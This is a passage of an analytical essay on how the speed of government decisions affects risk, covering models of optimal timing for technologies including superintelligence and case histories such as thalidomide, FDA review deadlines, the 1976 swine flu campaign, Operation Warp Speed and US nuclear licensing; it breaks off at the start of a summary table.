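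*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the timing of advanced AI to the timing of surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Each day without surgery carries a small chance of death, and these chances add up. The operation carries a much larger chance of death, but only once. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon will soon be available, but much less sense if the operation will be just as dangerous next year.

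Binder turned this trade-off into a model. Let h be the yearly background hazard, p the transition risk if the change happens today, and k the rate at which preparation reduces that risk. If a society waits T years and then makes the change, its chance of surviving both dangers is

e^(−hT) × (1 − p·e^(−kT))

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the bracket is the chance of then making the change safely. Waiting helps as long as another year of preparation raises the chance of a safe change by a larger proportion than the background hazard takes away. The two balance at

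T = (1/k) × ln(p(h + k)/h)

If this gives zero or a negative number, the society should make the change at once.

Suppose that the transition risk is 10 per cent today and that preparation reduces it at a rate of 0.2 a year. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If the background hazard is 0.2 per cent a year, the best delay is about 11.6 years. If the hazard is 2 per cent a year, the best delay is about half a year. The table shows the chance of survival after different delays.

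| Delay | Hazard 0.2% a year, with preparation | Hazard 2% a year, with preparation | Hazard 0.2% a year, no preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 years | 96.7% | 80.8% | 88.2% |
| 50 years | 90.5% | 36.8% | 81.4% |

When the background hazard is low, ten years of preparation removes about two thirds of the total risk. Waiting fifty years loses nearly all of this gain, because the transition becomes almost safe long before then while the background hazard keeps adding up. If nobody prepares, the transition gets no safer (k = 0) and every year of delay adds risk.

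As with Gan's two pauses in AI development, the benefit of waiting depends on how people use the time, and a slow government may also be slow to fund preparation. A government that is slow to approve a technology but quick to fund safety work would be in the first or middle column, depending on the hazard. One that is slow at both would be close to the last column, even with a low hazard.

In the model, the transition risk remaining at the best moment to act is h/(h + k), which is about 1 per cent in the low-hazard example and 9 per cent in the other. A government that fears for its own survival will use a higher h than the world as a whole should, so it will accept a larger risk. Binder points out that sharing a new safety technique could then increase total risk, if it makes a system just safe enough for the frightened government to use but still too dangerous for everyone else.

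In the model, a successful change ends the background hazard for good, but few technologies would do that. A vaccine may end one disease, but a new weapon usually leaves the old dangers in place and adds another. If a change would remove only part of the hazard, delay adds less risk than the formula implies.

### Does faster growth make the world safer?

Economic growth might affect both kinds of risk, and two economists have argued that slowing it is usually a mistake even for people who care only about survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. They start with a world in which the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the yearly danger at that level, and v(A) the speed at which technology is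 advancing when it gets there. The total danger over all time is then

X = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA

and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Technology passes through every level in either case, but if it advances twice as fast, the world spends half as long at each level. X falls by half. If X was 0.4, the chance of survival rises from about 67 to about 82 per cent.

This works only if advanced technology eventually makes the world very safe. If the yearly danger never falls towards zero, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping at today's level of technology is no better in this model, because today's danger then recurs every year until a catastrophe happens.

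Trammell and Aschenbrenner then give a reason to expect danger to fall. They let a planner choose x, the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and give up the rest for safety. The yearly danger becomes

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. Better technology raises the danger and sacrifice lowers it. They assume that β is larger than α, so a society can always make itself safer by keeping its consumption level and spending all further gains on safety.

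At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly. As they get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Eventually the planner begins to make sacrifices, and the danger falls. Plotted over time, it rises and then declines, which economists call a Kuznets curve. Long-term survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. (In the usual notation, γ must be above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5.)

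In their simulation, the danger is 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap forward in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This is a small gain for such a large leap, but most advocates of slowing down would expect the chance to fall.

The result depends on safety policy keeping up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed calendar, however fast technology moves. The yearly danger after t years is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total danger over all time is 2, which leaves a 14 per cent chance of survival. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total danger is infinite, so faster technology makes a catastrophe certain. A government that takes ten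 years to pass a law, regardless of events, is fairly close to this example, so slow government weakens the case for faster technology.

The result also changes if the danger is transition risk, which comes from introducing new technologies rather than from having them. A complete halt is then safest. Short of a halt, the effect of speed depends on whether two technologies are more dangerous when they arrive together than one after the other. If they are equally dangerous either way, speed makes no difference. With good policy, going faster can be safer when one safety measure covers several experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new diseases does. This advantage is smaller when every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

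Some readers doubt that poverty is the main obstacle to safety. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early draft that Aschenbrenner shared online in 2019, argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. The objection is strong because rich countries own most of the world's nuclear weapons. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that in an economy that AI controls, the AI may never pay for safety measures if people fix its goals before they realise that growth adds to the danger.

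Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their argument depends on reasonably good policy and that a severe, lasting policy failure could reverse it. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more cautiously that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They also say their argument is no reason to leave dangerous technologies unregulated, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They would oppose slowing technology in general but support safety measures that target a particular danger without slowing growth much.

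### How long to wait for superintelligence

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom applies the surgery comparison to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), counting only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. On those assumptions, launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97 per cent.

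That is a comparison between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, he gets a formula almost identical to the one above:

T = (1/k) × ln(p(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁))

m₀ is today's yearly death rate, 2.5 per cent in his model, and m₁ is the much lower rate after a successful launch. If the danger of a launch is now 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about eight months. If the danger starts at 50 per cent and falls at the same rate, the best delay is a little over nine years.

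The delays are short mostly because Bostrom counts ordinary deaths as part of the background hazard. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to prevent most of these deaths. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would leave them out. With a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, the same 20 per cent danger would then justify waiting about 29 years instead of eight months. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about AI and still disagree by decades about when to launch it.

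Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a powerful system has been built, when researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely.

Governments would find such a pause hard to time. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law could easily miss a window of six months, and if it acted in advance it would have to guess when the window would open. Bostrom lists many ways a badly managed pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. If it exempted national security, it could push the work into secret military programmes. It might also become permanent. He thinks a company with a clear lead could pause more safely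 than a government could, because its pause would end when a competitor caught up. But he notes that any such lead is now only a few months.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, a critic said that the paper's calculation assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people would quote it as a general case for speed. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people could be one part of a more complex view, and that he did not consider them the only correct standard.

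Both the reply and the critic's worry about how people will use the paper are reasonable. The 97 per cent figure is easy to repeat without its assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that superintelligence would quickly bring lives of 1,400 years. If it added only 20 years to the average life and did not improve the quality of life, Bostrom found that the highest acceptable risk of an immediate launch would fall to about a third.

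### Long stasis and sudden change

Pressure for a decision can build up while a government delays it. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner studied yearly changes in US federal spending on different programmes after the Second World War. Most budgets hardly moved in most years, few changed moderately, and a surprising number changed enormously. If officials had adjusted each budget steadily as new information arrived, the changes would have roughly followed a bell curve, with many moderate increases and cuts.

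Jones and Baumgartner use friction to explain why governments do little about a problem for years and then act abruptly. Leaders can attend to only a few problems at once, and many people have to agree before a budget changes, so the government doesn't respond to weak signals. When the signals become strong enough to overcome the friction, it makes up for years of inaction in one step. The pattern is stronger in budgets than in congressional hearings, which a committee can call by itself.

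Suppose the need for a safety agency's work grows by 5 per cent a year, but the government reacts only when the shortfall reaches 40 per cent. The agency's budget stays the same for seven years and then rises by about 41 per cent. The agency then has the right amount of money, but it has been underfunded for seven years and must now hire and train hundreds of people at once. It has also lost the chance to learn from smaller increases, the kind of learning Collingridge wanted. Agencies that put off using AI and then adopt it in a hurry could have the same problems.

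However, the budget figures show how large the changes were, not whether they were wise. A sudden increase can be the right response to a new danger. Friction also filters out some false alarms, much as Madison hoped the Senate would. A government with no friction might change course every month in response to noise, so the evidence better supports removing some friction than removing all of it.

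Technology can build up in a similar way. Bostrom describes a pause that stops companies from building stronger AI while chips and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, developers can combine several years of improvements at once, so AI advances in one jump and society has no chance to get used to the weaker systems in between. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until a dangerous system can run on an ordinary home computer, where it would be almost impossible to control.

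This argument depends on the pause not restricting work on chips and algorithms. It also assumes that demand for a technology keeps building, and Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, gives reasons to doubt that it always does. Societies have held back human cloning and geoengineering for decades without a sudden rush to use them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939, although infections were killing huge numbers of people. Grace concludes that economic pressure to develop technologies is weaker than people commonly think. Her examples are better evidence about technologies with few powerful backers than about AI, in which companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

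### The slow response to mirror life

Governments have had an unusually early warning about mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. Mirror versions of some small molecules could make useful drugs because they seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses, according to BBC Science Focus. The same qualities would be frightening in a mirror bacterium, because it could multiply and people, animals and plants might have little defence against it.

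In December 2024, a group of scientists published a technical report on the danger of mirror organisms and called for a moratorium on creating them. *Mirror Life*, by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, describes this call and an earlier case in which scientists voluntarily paused risky research on viruses before the government set rules. Voluntary restraint can make a slow government response safer, but only while every capable laboratory takes part.

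Since then official bodies have mostly studied and explained the problem. Experts met in Britain in January 2025 to advise policymakers, though their conclusions were not government policy. WHO published its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) in February. In March the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several basic parts, including enzymes. None of this would count as a response under Liu's test, which excludes statements and early consultations.

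It is unclear when a binding rule on mirror biology might come. In June 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether, by the end of 2030, the U.S., EU, or UK would bring mirror biology under its rules for research with dangerous uses (*Will government agencies in the U.S., EU, or UK classify mirror biology*, 2025).

This pace may still be fast enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated in October that mirror bacteria were probably at least ten years away, though a determined effort could shorten that. It also saw little benefit in making them, so a ban would give up far less than an early ban on nuclear technology would have. Collingridge's dilemma is much milder here than it was for the car, because scientists have identified the main danger before anyone has built the organism or any industry depends on it.

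In a 2026 LessWrong discussion of the essay *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, commenters debated slow government, using mirror life as an example. One wanted to keep "some sand in the gears of government" to limit the damage when it does something its citizens oppose. Another replied that slow governments would soon lead to human extinction or give way to faster ones. About two years of discussion had produced no ban on mirror life, and this commenter thought such a delay was tolerable now but would not be if technology were advancing ten times faster. At that speed, a danger that would have been ten years away would arrive in one year, before the two years of discussion were over.

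A critic answered that a fast government is no more likely to be right, and may well be wrong more often. Dictators get things done, including stupid things, because nobody can refuse them. The defender of speed replied that "responding at all is better than not responding", and cited the rapid American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

That reply is too general, because a hasty response that nobody can undo can be worse than none. It is more convincing for mirror life, because a government could lift a ban on making whole mirror organisms if the danger turned out to be exaggerated, and little would have been lost in the meantime. But the ban's drafters would still need to take enough care to exempt the mirror molecules that could become medicines.

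## What happened when governments approved or expanded technologies slowly or quickly?

Medicines, vaccines and nuclear power offer some of the better evidence about the effects of speed, because governments have approved or expanded each of them both slowly and quickly. But officials tend to hurry when a danger looks urgent and take longer over products that look doubtful, so different results may come from these differing circumstances rather than from the speed of the decision.

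### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell a sedative called thalidomide. Doctors abroad were already giving it to pregnant women for nausea. By law, the company could start selling it after 60 days if the FDA did not object. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were inadequate. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the 60 days started again. Early in 1961 she read in a British journal that some long-term users had nerve damage, and she asked the company to show that the drug would not harm a fetus.

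Richardson-Merrell never got approval to sell thalidomide in the United States. In November 1961 a German doctor linked the drug to severe limb defects, and its manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany within days. Thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. West Germany had several thousand cases, while the United States, with about four times as many births, had 17 known cases. Those 17 were partly due to a gap in US law that let Richardson-Merrell give doctors about 2.5 million tablets for "trials" while its application was pending.

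This is unusually strong evidence that a delay prevented harm, since the same drug was on sale in similar countries during the same months. But Kelsey delayed the drug by asking for particular evidence, and an application left unread for 60 days would have gone through. She was also lucky that other countries had gone first, because the FDA learned about the birth defects from their use of the drug. If every country had waited, the defects might have appeared only after a later launch.

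Congress responded in 1962 by ending automatic approval and requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, and that patients lost more by going without new medicines than they gained by avoiding useless ones. Other countries also had fewer new drugs in those years, so the law was probably not the only cause. Still, regulators have a reason to be too slow, because a patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug is much harder to notice than a child injured by an approved one.

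### Deadlines for drug reviews

By the late 1980s people with AIDS were demonstrating outside the FDA because it took so long to approve treatments. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies would pay fees to fund more FDA reviewers, and in return the agency would aim to decide by set dates. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives the later targets as deciding on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months and on priority drugs within six. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. The law shortened the FDA's reviews, but companies still had to run the same trials.

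*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs that it approved at other times. In the original figures, 14 per cent of the deadline drugs later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter agreed that some were real, corrected them and added newer cases. In the revised results, reported in Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved on deadline between 1993 and 2005 later received the FDA's most severe warning or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. Carpenter admitted he had "omitted four or five of the black box warnings" but said that the FDA had missed many too, according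 to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He also published the raw data online.

The correction cut the ratio between the two groups from almost 5:1 to 3:1. The percentages are also based on few drugs, about 13 in one group and 11 in the other, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 percentage points. The FDA also did not choose at random which drugs to approve at the last minute. It may approve drugs with an obvious benefit and a clean record early, leaving the doubtful ones for the final weeks. Those doubtful drugs might have had more problems later even if the reviewers had taken another year.

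Some evidence does point to the deadline itself. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, notes that approvals began to cluster just before the deadlines after the 1992 law. So many reviews would be unlikely to finish in those weeks without a deadline. In a second study in 2012, Carpenter and three colleagues examined the FDA's meetings with outside advisers and suggested that a deadline may do harm by leaving less time for the last stage of deliberation, when reviewers settle warnings and doses. If so, the remedy would be a short extension for hard cases, and a return to 33-month reviews would be a large overcorrection.

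Carpenter's study compares drugs within the faster system, so it cannot show whether the 1992 law did more harm than good. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) addressed that question in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* by estimating how much sooner drugs had reached patients and what the extra time was worth. Their working paper, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), put the gain at the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and the loss from drugs that the FDA approved and companies later withdrew at no more than about 56,000. They called the second figure an extreme upper bound because it attributes every withdrawal to the law and assumes that none of those drugs helped anybody.

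Both figures are less certain than they look. The gain is a sum of money, including drug companies' profits, converted into years of life at about $100,000 each, rather than a count of patients who lived longer. The loss is based on side effects that doctors, patients and companies reported to the FDA, but most side effects go unreported.

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after a six-month priority review, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Reports to the FDA suggested 1,349 deaths, but David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues compared the medical records of people who took Vioxx with those of people on similar drugs. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States, of which 44 per cent were probably fatal. The lower figure implies about 38,700 deaths. If each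 death took away 16.2 years of life, as the original calculation assumed, Vioxx alone took away about 627,000 years, twice the highest estimate of the law's benefits.

An FDA official objected that these deaths were estimated with a mathematical model, but so were the benefits. The more serious problem is deciding how many of the deaths to blame on fast review. In 2000, after Vioxx was approved, a large trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking it as among those taking an older painkiller. The FDA did not add the finding to the drug's label until 2002, and sales continued for another two years. The 1992 law set deadlines for approval decisions but none for responding to later evidence of harm. A faster response in 2000 would have saved many people, while a longer review in 1999 might still have missed the danger.

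### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with influenza. Laboratory tests found swine flu in four of them, including the one who died. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and that nobody under 50 would have any specific protection. In March President Gerald Ford announced that the government would vaccinate everyone in the country by the end of the year.

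Harvard's Richard Neustadt, who studied the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, investigated the campaign at the request of the next health secretary. They report in *The Swine Flu Affair* that Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began late, on 1 October, mainly because insurers would not cover the manufacturers until Congress took on their liability. More than 40 million civilians got the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season, but the epidemic never came. Officials suspended the campaign on 16 December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses and sometimes kills.

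*Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of the history, puts the increase at about one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases among 45 million people. The risk was far too small for any ordinary trial to detect. In a trial of 5,000 people, there would be a 95 per cent chance of no extra cases. Haste was therefore not the reason officials missed the disorder when they approved the vaccine, and a few more months of testing would not have revealed it. Health officials detected it through a new surveillance system that they had set up for the campaign, and the system worked well.

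The decision to vaccinate is also easier to defend than its reputation suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 people died of the disorder and that the same injections would have prevented 10,000 deaths in a pandemic. Counting only lives, the campaign would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.3 per cent. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, by two of the officials who ran the campaign, similarly argues that the protection would have far outweighed the small apparent risk if the virus had been spreading.

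But this compares the campaign with doing nothing, and the government could instead have had the vaccine made and decided later whether to use it. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that David Sencer, the head of the federal Center for Disease Control, had bundled two decisions: whether to make the vaccine, and whether to inject 200 million people in the autumn. Manufacturers needed an answer on the first within about two weeks, because they grow flu vaccine in eggs and had to order the eggs. The second didn't have to be decided in March. By tying them together, Sencer won quick approval for both, but everyone from him to the president then had only two weeks to examine a plan for mass vaccination.

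The government could have ordered the vaccine and waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, before using it. Fineberg later told WNYC Studios that making the vaccine was like buying insurance, and that the decision had failed to separate making it from using it. Russell Alexander, one of Sencer's advisers, had asked at the time what evidence would make them change course. Nobody worked out an answer, so when summer came without another case, Ford had no agreed reason to reconsider. He had been told only that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown.

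Stockpiling the vaccine would have carried its own risk, because influenza can spread quickly and a vaccine takes about two weeks to work. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. That might have been soon enough if the outbreak began in summer. In 1957 a new flu virus reached the United States in June, but the main wave did not peak until October. After an outbreak in December, two months could have been much too long. The government could have allowed for this by setting a trigger for vaccination that required less evidence in the autumn than in June.

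### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to produce Covid vaccines within months. Developers usually finish one stage before they pay for the next, because most candidates fail and factories are expensive. The government ran the stages at the same time, paying companies to start manufacturing during the trials and accepting that it might have to throw the doses away. It also backed several vaccines that worked in different ways, so that if one approach failed, another might still work.

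The main trials of Moderna's and Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccines were large despite the rush. Moderna's had about 30,000 participants and Pfizer's more than 40,000, and half of them received a placebo. In October 2020 the FDA asked companies to follow at least half of their participants for two months after the final dose before seeking emergency authorisation. The White House had resisted this requirement, which made it almost impossible to authorise a vaccine before the presidential election in November. The trials found both vaccines about 95 per cent effective at preventing illness, and the FDA authorised them in December.

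Until the trial results came in, the extra risk of failure was only to the government's money. If a vaccine had not worked, taxpayers would have lost billions of dollars, but nobody outside the trials would have been injected with it. Some of the money went on vaccines that Americans never received, including AstraZeneca's, which Britain and many other countries used but the FDA never authorised. Contamination at a Baltimore factory that was rushing production also ruined up to 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but inspectors found the problem before anyone received them.

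Warp Speed separated producing a vaccine from injecting people with it, which the government had failed to do in 1976. Its choice was also easier, because by the time it had doses, Covid was killing thousands of Americans a day and officials didn't have to guess whether a pandemic would come. The programme also drew on years of research into coronaviruses and mRNA, the molecule that both of the first vaccines used. Spending the same money in the same way on an HIV vaccine might well have produced nothing.

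Rare side effects still appeared only after widespread use. In April 2021 American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding six cases of an unusual clotting disorder among nearly seven million recipients. They resumed its use ten days later with a warning, and in 2022 the FDA restricted it to people who could not or would not take another vaccine. This response was quicker than the withdrawal of Vioxx, which came four years after a trial gave warning of its risks. Officials could pause the Johnson & Johnson vaccine without leaving people unprotected because two other vaccines were available.

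### How reactors grew in the 1960s

A government can stop a vaccination campaign within a day, but a nuclear power station takes years to build and its owners expect it to run for decades. In *The Demise of Nuclear Energy?* (1989), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse argue that the American nuclear industry got into trouble because it scaled up faster than it could learn from operating experience.

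The first full-scale civilian nuclear plant in the United States opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 and produced 60 megawatts. Its design grew out of the navy's reactors for submarines and ships. That design suited a small vessel but was not obviously the safest choice for a large plant near a city. From 1963 two manufacturers, General Electric and Westinghouse, offered complete plants at fixed prices to win customers, and utilities rushed to buy them. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, ordered two reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts each, when no commercial reactor running in the country produced as much as 300 megawatts. Utilities had ordered dozens of large plants before they had run one for long enough to learn how it behaved.

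Larger reactors posed a different safety problem. If the fuel in a small reactor melted, a strong sealed building could be expected to hold in the radioactive material. But the fuel in a large reactor produces so much heat after shutdown that, if it melted, it might break through the building. In 1966 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, warned the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, about this danger. Regulators could no longer rely mainly on containing a meltdown, so they had to prevent one.

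That is much harder to prove, because engineers have to think of every way cooling might fail. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, much of the emergency cooling water escaped before it reached the simulated core. The commission repeatedly tightened its requirements, often for plants already under construction. Builders had to change designs partway through, as the makers of the F-35 fighter later did, and costs rose steeply.

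The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania fits the argument. The reactor had been in commercial operation for only three months when a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut off the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted, but the containment building held and very little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck in 1977 at an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, but nobody had passed a clear warning to the crew in Pennsylvania. The industry had the operating experience it needed here but failed to use it, and slower growth alone would not have fixed that.

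Morone and Woodhouse would have preferred scaling up in smaller steps and doing more work on designs that shut down safely without pumps or operators. Their view is reasonable, but the scale-up was not the only reason the industry declined. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, in part because electricity demand grew far more slowly than they had forecast and interest rates were high. They also cancelled many coal plants. France expanded nuclear power very quickly after 1974 and succeeded fairly well by repeating a few standard designs, though it had the advantage of starting from an American design that others had already built. Its record suggests that building many copies of a large reactor quickly is less risky than rapidly increasing reactor size.

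### Slow licensing and early closures

Slow approval has also been expensive, though licensing is not to blame for every problem. NuScale, an American company, applied in December 2016 for approval of a small nuclear reactor made of factory-built modules. The company says it spent more than $500 million on the design and the application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished its technical review in 2020 but did not complete the formal certification until January 2023. In November of that year, NuScale and its customers cancelled their first project because the expected price of its electricity had risen too far.

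Construction has often caused longer delays than licensing. The NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, roughly twice the original estimate. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that the cost of American containment buildings had more than doubled since 1976. Safety rules explained only part of the increase, and falling productivity on building sites was another major cause.

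The harm from delaying a nuclear reactor depends on what generates the electricity instead. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time generates about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. One well-known estimate, based on European data, is that air pollution kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of coal power and about 3 per terawatt-hour of gas power. At those rates, a year's delay would cause nearly 200 deaths if coal replaced the reactor's output and about 24 if gas did. American coal plants now emit less than those European plants did, so the coal figure is probably too high for the United States, but pollution would still kill people in each year of delay.

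Economists have measured the effect of closures more directly. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Germany took its oldest reactors offline within days and never restarted them. It closed the last of the others in 2023. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used data on individual power plants to estimate which ones would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They concluded that coal had replaced much of the nuclear power and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The estimate depends on an assumption about how deadly a small rise in pollution is, but half as many deaths would still add up to thousands over a decade.

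Germany decided quickly to phase out nuclear power. Its government had agreed to extend the reactors' lives only months before Fukushima, and the official safety review after the accident found no new defect that required immediate closure. The decision has been very hard to reverse because the owners have since dismantled much of the equipment. Governments can abandon a technology too soon, although people who fear hasty action usually worry about adopting one too soon.

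### The 2025 order to license reactors faster

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to speed up licensing and rewrite its regulations. According to NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the agency had nine months to propose new rules and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish them. Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, reports that the aim is to cut approval times for new reactors to 18 months.

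The rewriting has itself run late. In March 2026 officials said they were on target, according to *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (Nuclear News, 2026). By May the agency had finished five of 27 planned rules. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters "We are not rushing our work" but conceded that some rules would miss the deadline, POWER Magazine reported. The main change to reactor licensing, a 553-page document, was still a proposal in July, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). In September Nieh told Murphy that the work would continue "well into next year". Public comments and a White House review take time, but some comments may prevent mistakes.

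Licensing sped up before most of the new rules existed. In its account of the first year, the NRC (2026) lists a construction permit for TerraPower's advanced reactor in Wyoming, the first of its kind in decades, and licence renewals for 18 existing reactors, one of which it completed in under 12 months, its fastest ever. It also allowed the Palisades plant in Michigan to return to service after its owner had begun to decommission it, a first for an American plant. A closure can therefore sometimes be reversed before the plant is dismantled. Staff had been studying most of these plants and applications since before the order, so the decisions cannot be credited entirely to it.

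Test reactors have moved much faster. Under a separate order, the Department of Energy can authorise experimental reactors without an NRC licence, and it aimed to have three running by 4 July 2026. Four met the deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). The fourth, Aalo Atomics' reactor, went from groundbreaking to a self-sustaining chain reaction in less than eight months.

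That test was at "zero power", meaning that the chain reaction sustained itself but made almost no heat (Department of Energy, 2026). It properly tested the fuel and the controls, but it reveals little about how the cooling system or the materials hold up at full temperature, which is where large reactors had problems in the 1960s. Aalo plans to generate 10 megawatts in 2027 and is already moving into a factory for mass production. Its reactors are about a hundredth of the size of those that utilities ordered in 1966, so a fault in one would do far less damage. But if engineers discover a fault after the factory has built 200 reactors, all of them could have it.

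Some of the new rules still require companies to produce evidence but spare them from repeating work. In October the NRC allowed companies to use results from government test reactors when they apply for commercial licences. They must still identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Like the idea of letting one military office accept another's security review, this approach is less reliable if the two cases are less alike than they seem. Another October rule sorts legal challenges to a licence by difficulty, so that most end within about a year and the simplest in six months, Newsroom America reports.

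A November rule is more worrying because it narrows the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which warned about molten fuel in 1966. The agency had listed the rule in March as "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions", but the final version is milder. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, and its chairman supports the change.

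It makes sense not to have scarce experts review the tenth copy of a familiar plant, but the committee's most important warning was about a familiar type of reactor that had grown larger. Whether it is safe to limit the committee to significant matters depends on who decides what is significant, and on whether the committee can take up a subject that the agency thinks is settled. Finan (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, makes a similar point about six bills that a House committee approved unanimously in September, some of which deal with hearings, staffing and independent review. She expects them to last only if they preserve safety oversight and public confidence while making the agency more efficient.

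Nobody can yet say whether faster licensing has made nuclear power more or less safe. Severe accidents are so rare that even a large change in their frequency could take decades to show up. If the yearly chance of a severe accident at each reactor rose tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, a fleet of 100 reactors would still have about a 90 per cent chance of having none in ten years. An accident-free record by 2030 would therefore be weak evidence that the reforms were safe, so regulators have to judge them by the quality of the tests and reviews.

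### What separates good speed from bad

How long a government took to decide is, by itself, a poor predictor of how the decision turned out. It is more useful to know whether officials kept the step that would have revealed the main danger, and whether they could reverse the decision once they knew about that danger.

| Decision | Evidence on the main danger | Could officials undo it? |
|---|---|---|
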